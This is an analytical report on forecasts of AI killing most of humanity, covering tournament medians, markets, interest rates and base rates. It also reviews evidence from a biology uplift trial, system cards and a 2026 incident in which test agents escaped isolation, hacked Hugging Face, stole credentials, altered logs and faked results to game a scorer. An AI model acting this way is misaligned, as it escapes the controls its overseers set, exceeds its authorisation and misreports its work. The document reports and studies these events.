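| Group | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 88 superforecasters | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 30 AI experts | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
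| 29 AI experts | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

On the exceedance curve, these medians put the chance of losing at least 75 per cent of humanity by 2100 at roughly 0.4 to 2 per cent for the superforecasters and 3 to 12 per cent for the experts. These limits hold for group medians because, if each person's estimate for a 75 per cent loss lies between their other two estimates, the median of those estimates must lie between the other two medians.

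The limits for AI are only four to six times apart because both groups thought an AI catastrophe had a substantial chance of ending in extinction. Dividing the medians suggests that this chance was about 18 per cent for the superforecasters and 25 per cent for the experts. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was more likely (4 per cent) than an AI one, but they put extinction from nuclear weapons at only 0.074 per cent. Their limits for a nuclear war that kills 75 per cent of people are therefore 54 times apart, and the forecasts give very little indication of where the probability lies between them.

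The experts' 12 per cent is a reliable upper limit only for faster disasters, because a catastrophe is defined by deaths within a five-year window. If AI systems killed just under 10 per cent of the remaining population in every five-year period, about 77 per cent of people would be dead after 70 years (1 − 0.9¹⁴), yet no single period would count as a catastrophe. The figure may therefore understate the danger from gradual disempowerment.

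Forecasts also depend on which catastrophes forecasters attribute to AI. If an engineered virus kills billions and its makers had help from an AI system, one forecaster might count it as an AI catastrophe and another as a biological one. In a survey after the tournament, participants put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 0.8 per cent. Even if AI contributed to all of these catastrophes and the superforecasters had left them out of their AI forecast, including them would raise its upper limit only to about 2.9 per cent. Adding every nuclear catastrophe as well would raise it to 6.9 per cent.

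The forecasts are also old, since participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The experts were a small and mixed group. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he met only a fraction of the participants, and the institute says its experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories.

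Participants could give a low forecast and still think the problem important. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these threats, and they changed to that answer after the tournament.

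### Why months of discussion changed so little

The two groups didn't converge. In their analysis of the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were sifting evidence methodically, since people who do that and share what they know should move closer together. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they won't be embarrassed by the results for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

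McCluskey has a more ordinary explanation. The central disagreements about AI got little time because the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked everyone to work on at least 15. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress looked like earlier bouts of hype, an argument he found hard to answer in 2022. His main success was with a participant who was puzzled by how an AI could understand cause and effect, and who came to imagine that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey thought this participant probably had other doubts but never got round to describing them.

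People who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median forecasts for 2100 were 1.82 per cent for a catastrophe and 0.088 per cent for extinction. Among the top fifth of AI experts they were 3 and 0.24 per cent, far below the figures for experts as a whole. Nobody has shown that people who predict opinions well also predict the distant future well, so this is not strong evidence for the lower numbers. The top fifth of experts was also only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts.

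### A question about 60 per cent of humanity

In April and May 2023 the institute ran another study, with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI took part for eight weeks. The researchers chose them because they disagreed, so neither group's median represents the views of any wider population. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of the concerned participants.

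One of the questions covers an outcome closer to the loss of three quarters of humanity than any in the tournament. Participants estimated the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 60 per cent of people within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent. These figures are upper limits for a loss of at least 75 per cent within five years, which can't be more likely than a loss of more than 60 per cent.

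The study's main question, about the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, gives a rough lower limit for each group's forecast of a 75 per cent loss. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below a trillion dollars a year. Almost any such event would involve losing far more than three quarters of humanity, though perhaps over more than five years. The concerned group's final forecast was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Their forecasts for a 75 per cent loss should therefore be somewhere near 20 to 32 per cent for the concerned group and 0.12 to 1 per cent for the sceptics.

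The sceptics considered the death of 60 per cent of humanity about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, whereas the concerned group considered it less than twice as likely. Some sceptics expected that AI would have trouble killing people in remote places, or that societies would respond once a disaster had begun. But even for the 60 per cent threshold, the groups' medians differed by a factor of 32, so they disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive.

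The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the problem and the concerned group 31. Participants held one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view, and they questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups came to explain the opposing arguments well, but the sceptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave as a reason that politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

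The discussion revealed that the groups disagreed far less about the distant future. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically important intellectual work. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30 per cent, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

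Many of the sceptics didn't find their own numbers reassuring. One wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity warrants the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, since both are "too damn high". With a world population of 8.3 billion, the 1 per cent chance means about 50 million expected deaths.

### How accurate the short-term forecasts were

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, covering weapons, climate technology and AI. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

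| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

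The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035, ten years too late, and the experts' was 2030. Across all the questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a reason to pay more attention to the group medians than to any one person's p(doom).

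The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Neither side can therefore cite its record in the tournament as a reason to believe its forecast of extinction. The result doesn't show that skill is irrelevant, because with only 38 questions, luck in the scores could hide a weak connection.

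### What faster progress implies about deaths

In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Their answers can be used to check how far underestimating AI's abilities would lead forecasters to underestimate its dangers.

| Forecast of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
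| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row covers only people who answered the later survey, so its figures are lower than the tournament's medians. The superforecasters' estimate rose more than fourfold when they assumed such AI would arrive, but it was still only half of the experts' estimate without that assumption. If the superforecasters' only mistake was to expect progress too late, correcting it would raise their estimate to about 1 per cent. Even that may be slightly too high for AI alone, since the conditional questions covered extinction from any cause.

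The correction may need to be larger. The assumption covers every date up to 2070, but general AI in 2030 would leave much less time to learn how to control it than general AI in 2065. People who misjudged what AI systems could do in mathematics may also misjudge what more advanced systems could do in a conflict with humans.

In the same set of forecasts, however, participants overestimated progress in climate technology, which depends on factories and equipment. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 4.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, but it cost 7.50. They expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the true figure was about 10,000. Software had advanced faster than expected and physical industry more slowly. An AI system trying to kill billions of people would probably need physical industry as well as software,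 so high scores on mathematics tests are a reason to expect dangerous AI sooner but a weaker reason to expect it to be deadlier.

### Later forecasts by people and machines

Metaculus lets anyone forecast and update at any time, so its numbers should be more current than a tournament's. They have also tended to be higher. Hadshar quotes a Metaculus forecast of 3.99 per cent for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and lists another, of 1.9 per cent, beside the tournament's forecasts of extinction. Those figures would put the chance of losing 75 per cent of humanity between 2 and 4 per cent, above the superforecasters' range.

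According to *The Extinction Tournament*, Metaculus users' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6 per cent in the summer of 2022 to 15 per cent a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Users have estimated elsewhere on the platform that 30 per cent of such catastrophes would reduce the population by 95 per cent or more, which would put the chance of losing three quarters of humanity between 4.5 and 15 per cent. The post suggests that the superforecasters might have gone from 2 to about 5 per cent if they had reacted in proportion to Metaculus users. But the sceptics in the 2023 study, most of whom were superforecasters, hardly changed their estimates in the months after GPT-4 appeared. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so people interested in AI risk are probably over-represented among those who forecast it.

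The next table lists the limits these forecasts place on the chance that AI will kill at least 75 per cent of humanity by 2100.

| Forecasters | Year | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| The top fifth of them at predicting others | 2022 | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | 3% | 12% |
| The top fifth of them at predicting others | 2022 | 0.24% | 3% |
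| Metaculus users, in Hadshar | 2022 | 1.9% | 3.99% |
| Sceptics in the later study | 2023 | 0.12% | 1% |
| Concerned participants in the later study | 2023 | 20% | 32% |

All of these are at least three years old, which is a long time in AI. The institute has since set up LEAP, a panel of experts who forecast AI progress repeatedly, which will make it easier to track how their opinions change. But forecasts of progress don't include an estimate of deaths, and the conditional figures above show that people can agree on when general AI will arrive and still disagree widely about the risk.

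Automated systems now make forecasts too. In an experiment that The Independent published in September 2026, an automated forecaster put the risk over ten years at 0.85 per cent, less than a tenth of Hubinger's figure. Giving the figure to two decimal places doesn't make it more reliable. Such a system may have learned from published forecasts, in which case its answer partly repeats them. The same concern applies to the language models that gave roughly the same 10 per cent as surveyed researchers. A good record on elections or prices might not carry over to this risk, whether the forecaster is an automated system or a human superforecaster.

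### Why a market cannot price extinction

Prediction markets let people bet on events, and the price of a bet often gives a reasonable estimate of the event's probability. The price is not a good estimate for human extinction, because no winner would be alive to collect. If a contract paid 100 dollars in the event that AI killed everyone by 2036, even a buyer who was certain of that outcome would have no reason to pay anything for it. A seller who also expected it could accept any price, since he would never have to pay out. The contract would trade near zero whether the true chance was 0.1 per cent or 90 per cent.

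If a catastrophe killed 75 per cent of humanity, some of the winners would survive, but the price would still be far too low. Suppose a buyer thinks the chance of such a catastrophe is 10 per cent and has the same chance of surviving it as everyone else. Her chance of collecting the 100 dollars is 0.10 × 0.25, so the contract is worth 2.50 dollars to her instead of 10. Even that value assumes that the exchange is still in business and that the money it pays can still buy something, and neither is likely after 6.2 billion deaths. A market could give a useful price for the mildest events that count as catastrophes, which kill 10 per cent of humanity, because most buyers would survive.

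A worried person can avoid this problem by taking the money first. A sceptic might give her 100 dollars today in return for 200 in ten years if humanity is still here. If she thinks there is an even chance of extinction, she expects to repay 100 dollars on average and can use the money in the meantime. The sceptic thinks he has made a loan at 7.2 per cent a year. But an ordinary bank loan would also go unrepaid if humanity died out, so anyone who borrows or saves is already betting on whether humanity will survive.

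### What interest rates could show

That is why some economists look for signs of expected doom in interest rates. Savers give up money now in order to have more later. If they think they may not live to spend it, they will save less or demand a higher return, and people who expect to die soon will want to borrow more. Both push rates up. A standard approximation for the rate after inflation is

r ≈ ρ + θg + h

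Here ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of their spending, θ is how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance that everyone dies.

A 10 per cent chance of extinction over ten years is about 1.05 per cent a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)), so it should add roughly one percentage point to interest rates on ten-year loans. A 50 per cent chance would add about seven points, which is the rate in the sceptic's bet. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100 would add less than a hundredth of a point, too little to notice.

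Interest rates could therefore show whether investors as a whole assign a high probability to extinction within a decade or two. They can't distinguish between the lower forecasts, because inflation, government borrowing and central bank decisions can each move rates by more than a percentage point. High rates could also mean that investors expect AI to make everyone rich, since fast growth raises θg and so pushes rates up too.

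Even a clear signal from interest rates would only show what investors believe. An investor convinced that rates will rise can profit by betting against long-term bonds, but only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. Most people with savings have probably never considered how the risk of extinction should affect the return they ask for. Low rates are therefore some evidence that extinction is not widely expected, but they tell us very little about how likely it is.

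### Base rates and the choice of comparison

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened. For example, *The Extinction Tournament* estimates from centuries of records that there was about a 20 per cent chance of a natural pandemic meeting the tournament question's threshold before 2100. Medicine has improved, so a lower figure seems reasonable, and the superforecasters said 4 per cent and the experts 8 per cent. The two groups generally gave similar answers to questions with a long historical record. Their answers differed more on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, which have few or no precedents.

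A simple rule shows how much depends on the comparison. If an event hasn't happened in n years, and one has no other information, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years as

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

AI research has gone on for about 70 years without killing most of humanity, so the rule gives a chance of 10 ÷ 81, or 12 per cent, that it will do so in the next ten years. This is close to Hubinger's forecast. If we count instead from the origin of Homo sapiens, about 300,000 years ago, the chance drops to 0.003 per cent, making the first estimate almost 4,000 times the second. Neither estimate is very informative, because in nearly all of those years no AI system existed that could have killed everyone, and humanity's survival without such a system is not evidence of what one would do.

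The sceptics in the 2023 study started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. That comparison depends on which animals one counts, since rats and pigeons have done well. One concerned participant lowered his estimate during the study after learning more about how often other species died out when humans appeared.

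Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued about who should bear the burden of proof. One wrote that worried people have to rely on long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of good forecasters is a strong sign that it is wrong too. That is fair as a general rule, but the rule is based on how past arguments turned out, so, like the sceptic's appeal to history, it is less reliable when the situation is new.

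*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking analysts for two numbers instead of one: how strong the evidence is that a disaster will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If an analyst puts the first at 5 per cent and the second at 60, the remaining 35 per cent represents what she doesn't know. Her "belief" in the disaster is then 5 per cent, and its "plausibility", everything the contrary evidence doesn't rule out, is 40 per cent. Someone with a firm reason to say 5 per cent would give a much narrower range. A single p(doom) doesn't show this difference, but an official choosing a policy will still need to decide where in the range to act.

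### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. The best candidate was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but said that a demonstration of these abilities would worry them.

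The effect would still be small. The researchers illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9 per cent. If testers found these abilities by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's would hardly change, widening the gap between them. If testers didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 per cent. Weighting the two cases by how likely the pair considered them, the researchers expected the gap to shrink by only about 5 per cent.

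Other possible events would change only one group's forecasts. If most specialists accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, the concerned group's median would fall from 25 to 2 per cent, but the sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts. The sceptics' median for existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. They gave this a 0.2 per cent chance.

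## Evidence from tests and incidents involving current AI systems

Since the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, tests and accidents have produced some of the practical evidence that its sceptics found lacking. This evidence is about whether AI helps people make biological weapons, whether AI systems act against their developers' wishes, and whether they speed up the development of better AI. These would be early steps towards mass death. There is no direct evidence about the later steps, such as spreading a disease to most of the world or defeating governments that fight back, because nobody could safely test them.

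### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An experiment can partly test Eric Xing's objection that biological weapons require practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and researchers use it to carry genes into cells.

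Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
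| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| What specialists and superforecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

There were only nine successes in total, so the small difference between the groups on the main measure could easily be chance. Forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and had also expected far more people to succeed without it. Because so few did, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if chatbots had doubled the odds of success.

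After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore reduce the chance of success somewhat or more than double it, though they estimated a probability of about 85 per cent that it helps. The AI group also got further through the procedures, even when its members didn't finish them.

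The chatbots gave useful instructions for growing cells, and the AI group managed that task about six days sooner. The chatbots were worse at a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching someone. This supports Xing's view that a good plan is not enough.

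The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. But it included only beginners, and a more experienced person might notice a chatbot's mistakes and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Even a novice who completed every task would have been a long way from producing a disease that could kill billions.

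### Stronger models and more skilled users

The trial's models, which included Claude Opus 4, are more than a year old. Anthropic says Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The company says its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence about them comes from their developers.

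Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

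CB-2 matters more for a forecast that three quarters of humanity will die. An attack with a known disease could kill many people, but no recorded pandemic has come near that share, so killing 6.2 billion people would probably require a new pathogen. The conclusion that the model falls short of CB-2 is therefore reassuring, but it depends on Anthropic's tests of its own model. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the decision, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with other organisations, run more trials with people and commission independent assessments.

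The trial measured the average effect of older models on beginners, while the CB-1 finding concerns what a much newer model could do for some users, so the two don't contradict each other.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One scientist was preparing a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily, and Anthropic found signs that the research was for a military body. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company said that the cases "provide evidence of capability" but could not show that anyone would use that capability to make a weapon. It also could not say that the scientists meant harm, because the same research can lead to a vaccine.

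Anthropic banned those users. The danger from models that have reached CB-1 depends heavily on whether such safeguards work, and they have sometimes been missing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months and that Anthropic disclosed this in August, when it also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The incident shows that a company's account of its safeguards can be wrong for a long time, though it does not show that anyone misused the model.

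### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about loss of control comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet and one another. The agents got around these restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

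Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier estimated the death toll of an AI takeover, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

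Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents had found how to get the answers by cheating, but believed an automated scorer would check how they had done it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

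The accepted explanation in July was that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as a primary cause, but it also found that many agents carried on after they had the right answer, to guard against a check the scorer might run. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

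### What the attack shows about unauthorised action

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the instructions. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" but cited the goal of finding a solution. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, partly because they tended to help their "peers".

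The incident is also some evidence for instrumental convergence. OpenAI says some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. David Thorstad had objected that a system whose goals extend only to its current task might not seek power. These agents sought a limited kind of power for the sake of a test score. But they had reduced safeguards and were working on tasks that rewarded hacking, so the incident doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

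The attack provides much less evidence about whether such agents would kill anyone. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the motive METR found was unrelated to harming people. This is only partly reassuring, because the theoretical argument doesn't require an AI to hate people. An agent that ignores limits to pass a test might also ignore them when the consequences are worse. It is unknown whether these agents would have done so, because the investigation did not cover their willingness to cause more severe harm.

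The incident also falls well short of RAND's four requirements for extinction. The agents showed no intention of killing everyone. They gained control of computers, but not of weapons or factories. They persuaded other agents to help them, but that isn't evidence that they could persuade people. They depended entirely on OpenAI's computers, so their activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July.

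The agents that METR studied made some progress in hiding what they were doing. At least a fifth showed interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small tests. Their stated reason was to deceive the scorer, not people, but altered records would also mislead human investigators.

OpenAI was slow to notice what the agents were doing. One of its teams had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand its significance. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July. By then the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI had the monitoring and limits on access that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, but both failed for days before people regained control.

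METR's account also has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but said they might have missed it. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators said they had disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

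### Whether the incident was an exception

The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of similar behaviour, in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The incidents vary greatly in seriousness, and calculating their rate would require knowing how many times people used agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent further incidents as agents become more capable.

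One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". The July agents caused real damage, but people still stopped them. Carlsmith expected this kind of intermediate failure, while Soares thought it might never happen. It is not yet clear how well developers will respond.

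Some evidence suggests that the problem can be reduced. OpenAI later repeated part of the test in a simulation that included decoy targets outside the assignment. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56 per cent of attempts, while Astra, a newer model, avoided them. These are OpenAI's own figures. The simulation closely resembled a failure the company already knew about, so a good result is weaker evidence about situations nobody has foreseen.

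The July attack demonstrated that agents can acquire resources, one of the abilities that Rosenberg and colleagues had listed as possible evidence. The agents used outside computers and stolen credentials. The attack did not establish that they could copy themselves to other computers or keep running after OpenAI tried to stop them, which were also on the list.

### AI systems that do AI research

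The forecasts of extinction within a decade depend heavily on AI systems improving their successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact share is uncertain.

Anthropic's other findings suggest that this large increase has not transformed the pace of research. In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and did not meet the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In the September system card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was still well below human researchers and that its contribution to the speed of research was in line with existing trends.

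These findings can fit together because the remaining human work still takes time. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

If AI took over 26 per cent of the work, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because AI-led work takes time and people have to check it. AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed, and 90 per cent to increase it tenfold.

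Under the same formula, a small gain now is weak evidence about the future, because most of the acceleration would come near the end. Raising the automated share of the work from 90 to 99 per cent would raise the speed-up factor from 10 to 100. But the last tasks, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, might also be the hardest to automate, and the experiments would still need time and computers. In its August assessment, quoted by International Business Times Australia, Anthropic mentioned only "early signs of potential acceleration".

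### How the risk can be "low" and above 10 per cent

In its September system card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from existing misaligned models as low. Its employee Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, mostly because he fears a future superintelligence.

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks today's models pose no risk of extinction. She gives a 40 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence within ten years, and a 30 per cent chance that it kills everyone if they do. Her forecast for the decade is

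0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

She can therefore rate the present risk at zero and still give a 12 per cent chance of extinction. If she spread the same risk evenly over the decade, the chance in the first year would be about 1.3 per cent, which few people would call a low risk of extinction.

A low rating for present models is therefore little evidence against Hubinger's forecast. The rating also isn't very firm. In July Anthropic called the alignment risk from Opus 5 "very low". By September it had raised its rating to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. "Low" has no number attached, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

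Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case partly on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. But in Anthropic's September tests, Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The *Risk Report* also acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they did, a correct rating of one model could be a poor guide to the next model.

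### The objection that present systems could not kill everyone

Some critics think the warnings go far beyond what AI can do. Business Today describes a discussion in MIT Technology Review in which one contributor argued that there is no realistic path from AI's present abilities to the death of everyone. Another was more cautious because some developments once dismissed as speculative have become more plausible.

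The tests and incidents support the first contributor's claim about present systems. Chatbots in 2025 gave beginners at most modest help with laboratory work, and the agents in July could break into computers but could not keep themselves running without people. The claim is less reassuring about the loss of three quarters of humanity. A large nuclear war might cause that loss, and neither the biology trial nor the Hugging Face attack tested whether AI could help start such a war.

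Hubinger and others who fear extinction can accept the critics' claim because their forecasts concern later systems. But anyone who dismisses good results from today's models because future systems will be different must be equally careful about drawing conclusions from bad ones. If the Hugging Face attack is a reason to expect dangerous behaviour from a superintelligence, Astra's better behaviour in the simulation is at least a slight reason not to expect it.
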